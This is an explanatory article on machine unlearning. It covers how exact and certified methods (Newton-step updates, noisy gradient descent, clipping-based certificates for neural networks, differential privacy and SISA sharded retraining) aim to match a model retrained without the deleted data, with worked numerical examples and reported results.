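# What indistinguishability from retraining promises in certified unlearning

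## What is machine unlearning, and why is it judged against a retrained model?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. The reason is usually a deletion request, made because a person has withdrawn consent to the use of their records or a developer has found that some of the data was unlicensed, poisoned or dangerous. Erasing the files doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Researchers therefore judge an unlearning method by how close the resulting model is to one trained without that data. The most ambitious methods, exact and certified unlearning, come with a proof of closeness.

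### Training, deletion and the retrained model

A training algorithm is a procedure that turns a dataset into a model. For a neural network, the model is a long list of numbers called parameters. The algorithm gives them random starting values, draws a small batch of records, measures how wrong the model's outputs are on that batch, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists several sources of randomness in this process, including the random choice of batches, their changing order from one pass to the next, and the unpredictable timing of parallel computations. Two runs on the same data will therefore normally produce different models. Training on a dataset defines a probability distribution over models, and each run draws one model from it. So we can't tell whether two models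 learned from the same data just by checking whether their parameters match.

Nobody can simply cut a record out of a finished network, because each training update builds on all the updates before it. A record that the algorithm used early on has some influence on every later update, and for deep networks there is no efficient way to calculate how much. One can delete a row from the training dataset, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against picturing the model as a database that works the same way.

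In a hypothetical example, a developer has trained a language model on a large collection of text in which 100 documents teach one hazardous fact, such as a step in making a toxin. The developer finds 60 of these documents and decides to delete them. These 60 are the forget set. The retain set is the rest of the collection, including the 40 hazardous documents the developer's search missed. The original model is the one trained on the whole collection. The retrained model is what the developer would get by starting over from fresh parameters and training on only the retain set, with all other settings unchanged.

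The 60 documents cannot have shaped the retrained model, because the training algorithm never received them. We can be sure of this without understanding how the network works internally. Bourtoule and colleagues call retraining the most convincing way to show that a record has no influence left, and describe it as a kind of certificate for the person whose data was removed.

Retraining means paying for a full training run and losing what the developer spent on the old one. If many people ask for deletion, the developer has to pay repeatedly, although handling requests in batches can save some money. The data may also be unavailable. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, point out that the owner of a deployed model often no longer has complete access to the original training data, which retraining requires.

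An unlearning method is judged against a retrained model that, in most cases of practical interest, nobody will build. The method has to match that model without having it to copy, and a proof that it succeeds has to rest on how training works rather than on a comparison of the two finished models.

### From the right to erasure to a definition

The legal pressure began with search engines in 2014, when the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten" in search results. By October of that year, Google had removed 171,183 links. Cao and Yang (2015) cited the ruling when they introduced the term machine unlearning in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Besides protecting privacy, they wanted to repair security systems after an attacker had slipped false examples into the training data, and to clear noise out of recommendation systems. A member of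 their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. News about the show kept arriving on his phone even after he deleted the search from his history, because the system had kept the preference it inferred from that search.

Their solution was to rewrite learning algorithms so that they use the data only through a small number of sums. A simple malware detector, for instance, may need only the number of malicious programs in the training data and the number of those that contained a certain piece of code. To forget one program, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the model. For this kind of detector, the result is identical to the model that retraining would produce. With a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining on a real dataset took 26 hours and unlearning took less than a second.

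Cao and Yang already judged unlearning against the retrained system. They called a method complete if the unlearned system and the retrained one give the same prediction for every possible input, and they estimated completeness as the share of test inputs on which the two agree. That share was 100% for three of their four systems and 99.4% for the fourth, a spam filter. They also noticed that retraining can produce many different models by chance, and they considered it enough for the unlearned model to match any one of them.

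That test is too lenient. Suppose that retraining without a certain record produces model A half the time and model B the other half, while a shortcut that adjusts the original model always produces A, because training on the record had moved the original model toward A. Every result of the shortcut is a model that retraining could have produced, so it passes the test. Yet someone who knows about the shortcut and sees A has evidence that the developer used the record and then deleted it, because A is twice as likely in that case as it is if the record was never there. This concern applies to Cao and Yang's treatment of algorithms that work by repeated adjustment. They subtract the record's contribution from the finished model, resume training from that point, and count the result as complete if the algorithm might by chance have started from the same place.

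Most unlearning papers now cite the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which came a year after Cao and Yang's paper. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, with exceptions for purposes such as public health and legal claims. It doesn't mention models, training or retraining. As Bogen and colleagues recount, researchers commonly read the article as covering both a person's records and any model that learned from them, and this reading is still in dispute. Even on that reading, destroying a whole model because one person out of thousands has asked for erasure looks excessive. Retraining without that person's records looks proportionate, so the technical question became how to get the same result with less computation. The retraining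 standard is therefore researchers' translation of a legal duty into technical terms, though it may be a sensible one.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, turned the yardstick into a definition that copes with chance. Their paper opens with an email from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. The email informed researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted anyone to use their data. By then researchers had trained thousands of models on the collection. To say what should happen to such a model, write *A* for the training algorithm, *D* for the dataset and *i* for the record to be deleted. A deletion operation *R* receives the dataset, the original model and the record's number, and returns a new model. Ginart and colleagues require, for every dataset and every record, that

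*R*(*D*, *A*(*D*), *i*) has the same probability distribution as *A*(*D* without *i*).

The left side represents deletion and the right side represents retraining. Each side is a probability distribution over the models that the procedure might return, and the two distributions must be identical. The shortcut in the example above fails because it always returns A, while retraining returns A half the time. If a method meets the requirement, the model gives an observer no basis for telling whether the developer deleted the record or never had it.

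Retraining from scratch trivially satisfies the definition for any training algorithm, so Ginart and colleagues conclude that deletion is difficult only because of the computation it takes. They also showed that deletion can be much faster than retraining in at least one setting, k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups around centres. One of their two methods rounds each centre to a coarse grid. Removing one point from a group of thousands barely moves the group's average, so the rounded centre usually stays where it was. The operator checks this against notes saved during training and retrains only if the deletion would have changed something. In a test with 1,000 random deletions from a dataset of about a million records, retraining took an average of 608 seconds per deletion and the rounding method took about one second. On images of handwritten digits, where each record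 has many more dimensions, the rounding method was only about twice as fast as retraining.

They caution that deletion in this sense protects only the deleted record. It does not keep the remaining records secret, or anything that can be inferred from them. For example, a procedure that published the entire dataset could fully support deletion by removing the deleted record and publishing the dataset again.

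### Exact, certified and merely tested

Methods that meet the definition of Ginart and colleagues perform exact unlearning, meaning that the model after deletion has the same distribution as the retrained model. The best-known example is sharded retraining, from Bourtoule and colleagues, in which the developer trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only the models whose data included a deleted record. Bogen and colleagues avoid the word "exact" because it suggests that such a method can exactly unlearn anything. The word applies only to the match with retraining, for a given list of records.

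Certified unlearning relaxes this requirement slightly. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo et al., 2019) allows the two distributions to differ within a bound set by two numbers, epsilon and delta, and requires a proof that the bound holds. This makes it possible to adjust the original model directly instead of retraining it, but the proofs depend on assumptions about the model. The paper deals mainly with linear classifiers. Their training error, unlike that of a typical neural network, has a single lowest point, and it is possible to calculate roughly how far that point moves when one record is removed.

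The remaining methods, by far the most common for language models, are empirical. A typical one adjusts the parameters to make the texts in the forget set less likely, while ordinary training on other texts preserves the model's other abilities. Developers test the resulting model and report the scores, but no theorem relates it to a retrained model. Papers often call these methods "approximate unlearning". Some use the same name for certified methods, so readers have to check whether the method comes with a proof.

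How informative an unlearning score is depends on the test. Some benchmarks include a retrained model for comparison, which is feasible when the forget set was used only in a short final stage of training. Others measure only whether the model still answers questions about the deleted material correctly. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object in *Position* that a model that refuses every question would do very well on such a test, while a retrained model would score worse because it would often give partly correct answers. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), found that reported results depend on how researchers construct the target, which data they retain, and whether they try to recover what the method supposedly removed.

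According to *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), the stronger guarantees, exact and certified, have so far not carried over to methods that adjust all of a large language model's parameters. Sharded retraining must be in place before training begins, so it does not help with a model that already exists.

### Two requests under one name

Cao and Yang, Ginart and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all considered requests to remove a particular record. When generative models arrived, people began to use "unlearning" for a different goal, which is to make a model lose its knowledge of something, or at least keep that knowledge out of its outputs. Bogen and colleagues call the two goals removal and suppression, and stress that they need different techniques and may be treated differently under the law.

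A request to delete training data lists the records to remove, and that list determines the retrained model used to judge success. If the request is instead to make a model ignorant of a topic, someone has to decide where the topic ends, and the training data can't settle that. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that should forget Stephen King. It is unclear whether that covers the facts of his life, the plots of his novels, quotations, or reviews of the films. Forgetting bomb-making could mean removing only step-by-step instructions, or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. For this reason Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the deletion of listed data and to call the rest by other names, such as suppression or editing. However, researchers still use the term more broadly. WMDP, a widely used benchmark in safety research, measures "unlearning"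 by how badly a model does on questions about biological, chemical and cyber risks, and involves no forget set in the original sense of a list of training records to delete.

The developer with the 100 documents could be making either request. If the aim is to drop the 60 documents, for instance because their publisher has withdrawn permission, then the retrained model is what the developer wants, and a certificate of closeness to it answers the request. The aim may instead be a model that does not know the hazardous fact, meaning it answers questions about the fact no better than guessing would under stated conditions of access. In that case, dropping the 60 documents is only a means to that end, and the retrained model still learns from the other 40, which remain in the retain set.

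## What does the epsilon-delta guarantee say, and how do methods meet it?

A developer who only has to drop the 60 documents needs to know how close the model after deletion must come to the retrained one, and how to prove it without retraining. Guo and colleagues took their measure of closeness from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics or models computed from personal records without exposing any one person. In the form that most later papers use, the guarantee holds if, for every set *T* of possible models,

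Pr[unlearned model in *T*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model in *T*] + δ,

and if the inequality still holds when the two models change places.

### Reading the inequality

The unlearned model is what the deletion procedure returns when given the original model and the forget set. The reference model comes from a procedure that never receives the forget set. The probabilities come only from the randomness in these two procedures, including any noise the developer adds on purpose. The data are treated as fixed, and the inequality has to hold for every dataset and every permitted forget set, so a person with a very unusual record gets the same protection as everyone else.

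*T* can be any set of models, such as all models whose first parameter is positive or all models that would reject a certain loan application. In the loan example, the inequality limits how much more likely the unlearned model is to reject the application than the reference model is. The same limit applies to anything an observer could compute from the model, but it restricts only the difference between the two models, not how much information either contains.

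The factor e^ε, which multiplies probabilities in the guarantee, is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1, 1.65 for ε = 0.5 and 2.72 for ε = 1. Suppose δ is zero and an observer thinks it equally likely that the developer deleted a record or never had it. After inspecting the model, the observer can be at most 62% sure of either answer for ε = 0.5 and 73% sure for ε = 1. For ε = 5 the limit is 99%, which is hardly any protection.

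The allowance δ, typically 10^-4 or 10^-5, permits rare outcomes that violate the limit set by the factor. Exact unlearning is the case ε = δ = 0.

The inequality must hold in both directions. The earlier shortcut always returns model A, while retraining returns A half the time and B half the time. For the set containing only A, the unlearned model has probability 1 and the retrained model has probability 0.5, so a factor of two is enough, or ε of about 0.69. For the set containing only B, the retrained model has probability 0.5 and the unlearned model has probability zero. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so δ would have to be at least 0.5, which would make the certificate worthless.

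### What counts as the reference model

Papers that use this inequality differ in which reference model they compare against. Guo and colleagues use the retrained model itself. Their training algorithm adds noise, so the reference model is noisy too, and the noise lowers accuracy from the start, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has also gone through the deletion procedure, but with an empty list of deletions. That procedure adds the noise, so training can be noise-free. In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) compare published models. The developer keeps the raw model private and adds noise to every release, whether it comes from a deletion or from full retraining.

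Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, combine these variants into one definition. It requires only that some procedure without access to the forget set would give nearly the same distribution of models. A developer could satisfy it with ε = δ = 0 by setting all parameters to zero after every request, because a procedure that never saw the data could do the same. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, warn that the definition guarantees indistinguishability but not a useful model.

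Alkhatib and colleagues criticize certified unlearning based on a test in which they applied a certified method to an image classifier and mapped which parts of a deleted image drove its prediction. The map looked clearly different from that of a plainly retrained model. This mismatch is compatible with the certificate, because certificates for noisy methods of this kind usually use a different reference, a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. Even two draws from one distribution can also differ. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect the unlearned model to behave like the plainly retrained one.

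### The released model and everything else in storage

A developer usually keeps more than the model it releases, and a thief or a court might obtain that additional material. Neel and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of guarantee. In ordinary unlearning, the developer may store the model without noise and start the next deletion from there. Only the published, noisy version has to satisfy the inequality. In what they call perfect unlearning, the developer stores only the noisy version, so the guarantee also covers the saved state. This requires more computation, because each deletion must first correct the error introduced by the previous deletion's noise.

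By this classification, the method of Guo and colleagues is perfect, since the developer has no cleaner copy of the model. The method also keeps a running total of its errors, which their definition leaves out. The guarantee of Sekhari and colleagues covers only the model. Their deletion procedure also needs stored statistics computed from all the training records, including those it will later delete, and the definition doesn't require these statistics to look as if the deleted records had never been there. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) certifies only the released models and states that an observer who could also see running times or aborted runs would require a separate analysis.

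Unlearning methods often have to store some information about the training data. For example, an algorithm that learns only the largest number in its dataset returns 9 whether the data are 2 and 9 or 8 and 9. If someone asks to delete the 9, retraining would give 2 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the developer can't tell from the trained model which result is right. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, use the same kind of ambiguity to prove limits on how well any procedure can match retraining if it receives only the model and the records to delete. A model built for such deletions may have to retain more about its training data than an ordinarily trained model would.

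Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, respond by changing the definition. They argue that the usual one protects against an attacker who knows the entire retain set and could rerun training on it, whereas a real attacker can get at most what the system has stored. In their example, an algorithm picks a random sample of the data, trains on it and throws the rest away. When asked to delete a record, it removes that record from the sample and retrains on what remains. This fails the usual definition, because retraining from scratch would have drawn a fresh sample of full size. Yet neither the model nor the stored sample reveals anything about the deleted record.

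The system-aware definition requires that every dataset *S* have a subset *S′*, fixed before any deletion request arrives, that satisfies the following condition. For every list of deletions, the system's complete stored state must be (ε, δ)-close to the state it would have reached by training on *S′* without the deleted records. If *S′* is all of *S* and the system stores only the model, this is the usual definition. In other cases, it is more lenient about the reference model but also covers everything the system stores.

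The gain can be large. A support vector machine is a classifier whose boundary depends on only a few training points. A system that stores only those points doesn't have to do anything to delete any other record. Other researchers have proved that exact unlearning of linear classifiers under the usual definition requires storing the whole dataset. Lu and colleagues also prove that *S′* without the deleted records reveals no more about those records than the full retain set does. But the person gives up the comparison with the model that all the remaining data would have produced.

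### Hiding a small error under noise

Most certified methods work in two steps. First, the developer adjusts the original model's parameters until they are provably within some distance *r* of the parameters that retraining would produce. Then the developer adds enough random noise to hide a difference of that size.

Without noise, getting close to the retrained model is not enough, however small *r* is. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training record affects exactly one weight. That weight is nonzero if the record was in the data and exactly zero otherwise. A deletion procedure that shrinks the weight to a tiny nonzero value produces a model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can still see that the record was there.

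Now let the developer add an independent random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. Unlearning and retraining then each produce a cloud of possible models, and the centres of the two clouds are at most *r* apart. For a model drawn from one cloud, the logarithm of the ratio between its two probability densities is

*r*²/(2σ²) + (*r*/σ)·*z*,

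where *z* is a standard Gaussian random number. If σ is much larger than *r*, this is nearly always close to zero. It exceeds ε only when *z* is unusually large, and δ pays for those cases. For ε below 1, a standard choice of noise that satisfies the guarantee is

σ = (*r*/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Sekhari and colleagues use this formula. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) also uses it, for models that many participants train together without a central server.

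For a distance *r* of 0.01, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5, the square root is about 4.84 and *r*/ε is 0.02, so σ is about 0.097. The noise added to each parameter thus has a standard deviation nearly ten times the whole distance it has to hide. With this much noise, the ratio of densities exceeds e^0.5 in fewer than one draw in a million.

This noise may be harmless in a model with ten parameters, where its total length is about 0.3. But the length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so concealing a displacement of 0.01 in a model with a million parameters takes noise of length about 0.097 × 1,000, or 97. Every parameter needs noise because the leftover error could point in any direction. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) bounds the expected distance between the released model and the ideal one by √(*r*² + σ²*d*) for *d* parameters, and with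 these numbers practically all of the bound comes from the noise. Neural networks are sensitive to disturbance. When Alkhatib and colleagues slightly perturbed the first-layer weights of five pretrained image classifiers, accuracy dropped and some predictions changed.

A developer can reduce the noise by accepting a larger ε or δ, which weakens the promise. Otherwise the developer has to shrink the distance *r*, and the methods differ in how they do this.

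### One Newton step on a linear model

The linear classifiers of Guo and colleagues multiply each feature of a record by a weight and add up the results. Training looks for the weights *w* that minimise

*L*(*w*) = Σ ℓᵢ(*w*) + (λ*n*/2)·‖*w*‖²,

where ℓᵢ(*w*) is the error on record *i*, *n* is the number of records and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. For common error functions, *L* is shaped like a bowl, and its lowest point, *ŵ*, is the original model.

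Suppose the developer has to delete record *n*. The new loss lacks that record's error and its share of the penalty. At *ŵ* the old loss has slope zero, so the slope of the new loss there must be −*g*, where

*g* = ∇ℓₙ(*ŵ*) + λ*ŵ*

is the slope that record *n* used to contribute. To find the bottom of the new bowl, treat it as a perfect parabola with the curvature *H* that it has at *ŵ* (*H* is the matrix of second derivatives). Its slope at a nearby point *w* is then −*g* + *H*(*w* − *ŵ*). Setting this to zero gives the updated model

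*w*⁻ = *ŵ* + *H*⁻¹*g*.

This is one step of Newton's method for finding a minimum. In least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so the step gives exactly the retrained model and needs no noise.

With other error functions the curvature changes along the way and the step misses slightly. The slope that remains at *w*⁻ is (*H′* − *H*)*H*⁻¹*g*, where *H′* is the curvature somewhere between the two points. To limit it, suppose that no single record's error has a slope steeper than *C*. Then *g* is at most 2*C* long. The penalty makes the curvature at least λ(*n* − 1), so the step *H*⁻¹*g* is at most 2*C*/(λ(*n* − 1)) long. If the second derivative of the error changes at a rate of at most γ, and the records have feature vectors no longer than 1, the curvature changes over the step by at most γ(*n* − 1) times the step's length. Multiplying these together gives

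remaining slope ≤ 4γ*C*² / (λ²(*n* − 1)).

In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, *C* is 1 and γ is 1/4. With a million records and λ = 0.01, the bound on the remaining slope is 0.01. Dividing this by the curvature, which is at least 10,000, puts *w*⁻ within about 0.000001 of the retrained model. The step itself may be up to 0.0002 long, but only the remaining distance from the retrained model needs to be hidden. Doubling the number of records halves the maximum step length and quarters the bound on that distance.

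The developer adds noise to the loss before training instead of to the finished model. The noise is a random linear term *b*·*w*, which tilts the loss. Each possible final model then corresponds to exactly one tilt. If retraining under one tilt produces a certain model, the Newton step produces the same model under a slightly different tilt, and the two tilts differ by exactly the remaining slope. When *b* comes from a distribution much wider than this difference, both tilts are almost equally likely, so it is hard to tell from the model whether the developer retrained or used the Newton step. If *b* is Gaussian, the required σ has nearly the same form as before, with the remaining slope in place of *r* and 1.5 in place of 1.25.

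Remaining slopes add up from one deletion to the next, and once their total exceeds what a tilt of the chosen size can hide, the developer has to retrain from scratch. Guo and colleagues allow more deletions before that point by calculating the error from the actual data, which gives figures several orders of magnitude below the worst case. In a test with a million photographs of scenes, they trained a linear classifier on features from a fixed network pretrained on public data. Lowering the accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1. One deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Some records add more to the total than others. In a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, the oddly shaped digits were the hardest to remove.

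This method works best when the dataset is large and the model has relatively few weights. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) examines the case where the number of weights *p* grows along with the number of records. After one Newton step, the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*p*. Each of the *p* weights gets noise proportional to that distance, so the total length of the noise doesn't shrink as *p* grows. After two Newton steps, the distance shrinks in proportion to *p*^-1.5, and the noise becomes negligible for large models.

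Sekhari and colleagues use nearly the same step but add the noise at deletion time. Their procedure uses a stored matrix of second derivatives instead of the training data. For a model with a million parameters, that matrix has a trillion entries.

### Noisy gradient steps

Neel and colleagues avoid the matrix by deleting a record with ordinary gradient descent on the remaining data, starting from the current model. They assume that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature lies between two positive limits everywhere. Each step then reduces the distance to the lowest point of the loss to at most a fixed fraction of its previous value. If the largest curvature is nine times the smallest, that fraction is 0.8, and 20 steps leave at most about 1% of the initial distance. Removing one record from a large dataset barely moves the lowest point, so the descent starts close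 to its target, whereas retraining would start far away. They then add Gaussian noise to hide the remaining distance.

*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds Gaussian noise at every step of both training and deletion. Each step updates the parameters using a small batch of records, adds the noise, and moves the parameters back into a ball of fixed radius if they have left it. After long training, the parameters settle into a stable probability distribution that depends only on the dataset and the order of the batches. Unlearning moves them from the distribution for the old dataset to the one for the new dataset.

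Two such distributions start close together if the datasets differ in one record, and under assumptions like those of Neel and colleagues, each step shrinks the distance between them by a constant factor. Because the steps add noise, this distance can be converted into a value of ε. The conversion uses a bound on the Rényi divergence, which scales with the square of the distance and translates into ε and δ. If each step multiplies distances by 0.99 and a pass through the data takes 100 steps, one pass reduces the bound to about 13% of its previous value. Chien and colleagues matched the accuracy of earlier gradient-based methods under the same privacy constraint with 2% of their gradient computations, or 10% when each step used the full dataset. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of successive deletion requests, whereas the bound in an earlier analysis, *Langevin Unlearning* (2024),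 grew exponentially.

New methods for models of this kind are still compared against these. For example, *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses the algorithms from *Descent-to-Delete* and *Langevin Unlearning* as its baselines.

### Certificates for neural networks

An ordinary neural network breaks the assumptions behind all these proofs. Its loss has many valleys, so two training runs that start close together can end far apart. Koloskova and colleagues get around this with clipping, which means shortening any vector that exceeds a set length. They first clip the whole parameter vector to length *C*₀. However different the original and the retrained model were, they are now at most 2*C*₀ apart. Then they fine-tune on the retain set for *T* steps, clip every gradient to length *C*₁ and add noise to the parameters each time.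 With learning rate η, one step can push two runs apart by at most 2η*C*₁, whatever the loss looks like. Without a penalty on large weights, the noise that suffices is

σ² = (9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²*T*)) · (*C*₀ + *C*₁η*T*)².

With more steps, each step needs less noise to cover the initial distance, but each step can also add divergence. The best number of steps is *C*₀/(η*C*₁). The developer can then continue with ordinary noise-free fine-tuning, which uses no deleted data and so can't weaken the certificate.

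Koloskova and colleagues tested this at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5 after deleting a random tenth of the data. They used a network with about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and one with 20,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the CIFAR-10 run they describe in detail, the noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, and fine-tuning then restored it. Reaching 40% accuracy took 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and reaching 50% took 23, compared with 30. The advantage shrinks as the accuracy target rises, and they concede that retraining may still be best for a developer with enough computing power.

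They also certified a larger classifier, but only its last layers were trained on the deletable data. The layers beneath came from ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on public photographs, and stayed fixed. The saving was small for this classifier. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the method reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, and retraining reached it after 34.

The noise does more damage in a bigger network. Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, an image model with several million parameters, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%. Another 300 steps of fine-tuning didn't restore it. They attribute the drop to the square-root growth from the worked example. The noise vector gets longer with every added parameter, while clipping caps the useful gradient at a fixed length.

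Their remedy is to divide the parameter space into blocks and treat one block at a time while the others stay frozen. The noise per parameter stays the same, but each step disturbs only a fraction of the network, which harms the model less than disturbing all of it at once. They also replace the worst-case distance 2*C*₀ with an estimate of how far the original model actually is from the retrained one. Together these changes prevented most of the collapse. However, the certificate now holds only if the estimate is right, and the estimate used in the experiments is not a proven bound.

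Dolgova and Stich give another argument for dropping the worst case. A certificate based on clipping covers every possible starting point, including random parameters. Suppose noisy fine-tuning could turn the original model into a good unlearned model much faster than retraining could. The guarantee implies that it would do nearly as well from a random start, which would make it a faster way to retrain. So unlearning with this type of certificate can't be both highly accurate and much faster than the best way of retraining.

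This casts some doubt on the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured. In their detailed CIFAR-10 run, the learning rate and the weight penalty together halve the old parameters at each of the 30 noisy steps, shrinking them to about a billionth of their original size. The original model therefore seems unlikely to account for much of the head start. A random start followed by the same steps might also have beaten their retraining baseline.

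ViT-Tiny appears to be the largest network that anyone has certified in full by 2026, and even there the usable version depends on an estimated distance. Large language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters. Koloskova and colleagues name this growth in dimension as a main limitation of their approach. The limitation may come from the available proofs rather than from certified unlearning itself. Dolgova and Stich show that the existing analysis needs a minimum amount of noise at each step, but they don't rule out that another method or a better proof would need less.

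### Differential privacy, or no deletion step at all

A developer can also prepare for deletions during training, so that a single request requires no work. A training algorithm is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the resulting models satisfy the same pair of inequalities. If one dataset is the full training data and the other omits the record to be deleted, the inequalities compare the original model directly with the retrained one. Guo and colleagues point out that the deletion procedure can therefore return the original model unchanged and still meet the guarantee. This works because training limits how much the model depends on any one record.

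Unlearning does not require privacy. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training records and gives a new case the label of the most similar one. It is not private at all, but the operator can unlearn a record exactly by erasing it.

The private model's guarantee weakens when more than one record is removed. For two records, the inequality has to be applied twice. The first application gives a factor of e^ε and an allowance of δ. The second multiplies both by e^ε and adds another δ, for a total factor of e^(2ε) and an allowance of (1 + e^ε)δ. For *k* records, a standard bound replaces ε with *k*ε and δ with *k*·e^(*k*ε)·δ. A model with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^-5 for one record therefore has ε = 5 for ten records, which gives a factor of 148 and an allowance of about 0.015. For the 60 hazardous documents, the factor is about ten trillion and the bound guarantees nothing useful.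 To cover all 60 with a total ε of 0.5, the developer would have to train with an ε of about 0.008 per document.

That much privacy lowers accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, Guo and colleagues compared methods that support ten deletions at a total ε of about 0.1. A fully private network had 22.7% accuracy. Another method used a private network only to extract features and trained a linear classifier on them, removing records from the classifier by Newton steps. It reached 71.2%. In the CIFAR-100 test by Koloskova and colleagues, private training stayed below 20% accuracy even with a far weaker ε of 50.

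Theoretical results support the same conclusion. Sekhari and colleagues define a method's deletion capacity as the number of records it can delete while its expected error on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. For differentially private training with *n* records and *d* parameters, this capacity grows like *n*/√*d*. For their own method, which applies to convex losses, it grows at least as fast as *n*/*d*^(1/4). With a million records and a million parameters, and ignoring constants, private training can handle 1,000 deletions and their method about 32,000. Private training has to hide each record's whole influence because it happens before anyone asks for a deletion. An unlearning procedure receives the list of records to delete, so it only has to hide its own small error.

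*Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) settled how many deletions private training can support, so a sharper analysis of private training won't close the gap between it and other unlearning methods. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) widened that gap with a method based on gradient descent. The number of deletions this method can support doesn't fall as the number of parameters grows, provided the deleted records resemble the rest.

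*Langevin Unlearning* combines the two approaches. The developer trains with a modest amount of privacy, then takes noisy gradient steps when a request arrives. The more private the original model is, the fewer steps the developer needs to reach the promised ε.

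## What does sharded retraining make exact?

Most certified methods let a record influence the whole model and then hide what remains of that influence under noise. Sharded retraining confines each record's influence to one part of the model. It needs no noise, it works for neural networks of any architecture, and its guarantee has ε = δ = 0. Bourtoule and colleagues call their version SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

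### Shards, slices and a vote

The developer splits the training data at random into *S* shards, with each record in exactly one shard, and divides each shard into *R* slices. Each shard has its own model, and the *S* models never exchange parameters or gradients. Each model starts from random parameters and trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on until it has trained on the whole shard. Before adding each new slice, the developer saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. The finished system makes predictions by majority vote of the *S* models.

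Suppose someone asks to delete a record in slice 4 of shard 7. The developer returns that shard's model to its checkpoint after slice 3, discards the later checkpoints, and resumes training without the record. The other shards' models stay the same.

With 20 shards and 50 slices, deleting a record from the last slice of a shard takes 1/510 of the work of full retraining, but the average saving is smaller. The later stages of training use more data and take most of the time, so deleting a record from a random slice means repeating about two thirds of its shard's training. Slicing therefore speeds up a single deletion by a factor of at most 1.5 on average, and sharding and slicing together speed it up by a factor of about 30. Slicing also requires disk space for the checkpoints.

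### Two histories with the same distribution

The result is exact because the complete set of 20 models has the same distribution whether the developer trains with the record and later deletes it as described, or the record was never in the data. The votes therefore have the same distribution too. The 19 models for the other shards train on the same records by the same procedure in both cases, so their distributions are the same. The checkpoint of shard 7 after slice 3 depends only on slices 1 to 3, which don't contain the record, so its distribution is also the same. From there, training continues in both cases with the same remaining records and fresh randomness. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the loss or the number of parameters, so it applies to networks that the noise-based proofs don't cover.

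Exactness depends on isolation. A record must not affect which shards the other records go to, and deletion requests must not depend on the trained models, a condition that an attacker can exploit. The rule for combining the models' votes must also be fixed. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to decide which model to trust for each input, but the controller would also learn from the training data and might need retraining after a deletion. The gain in accuracy was too small to justify that. *IDSISA* (2026) lets the models of different shards learn from each other, which improves accuracy but lets a record's influence spread. To restore exactness, the developer must retrain the model for every shard that the influence could have reached, including shards that never contained the record.

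In the second history, the developer also used sharded training, so the reference model is a committee of 20 models, each trained on about a twentieth of the retain set. Sharded retraining does not guarantee that the committee matches a single model trained on the whole retain set, and the committee may be much less accurate. Deletion is still exact, because the loss of accuracy comes from the sharding and is present in both histories.

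### Speed and accuracy in the original tests

Bourtoule and colleagues measured both effects in 2019, using 20 shards of 50 slices each. They deleted about 0.003% of each dataset in one batch and compared the retraining time with that of a single model.

| Dataset | Deletions | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
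| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

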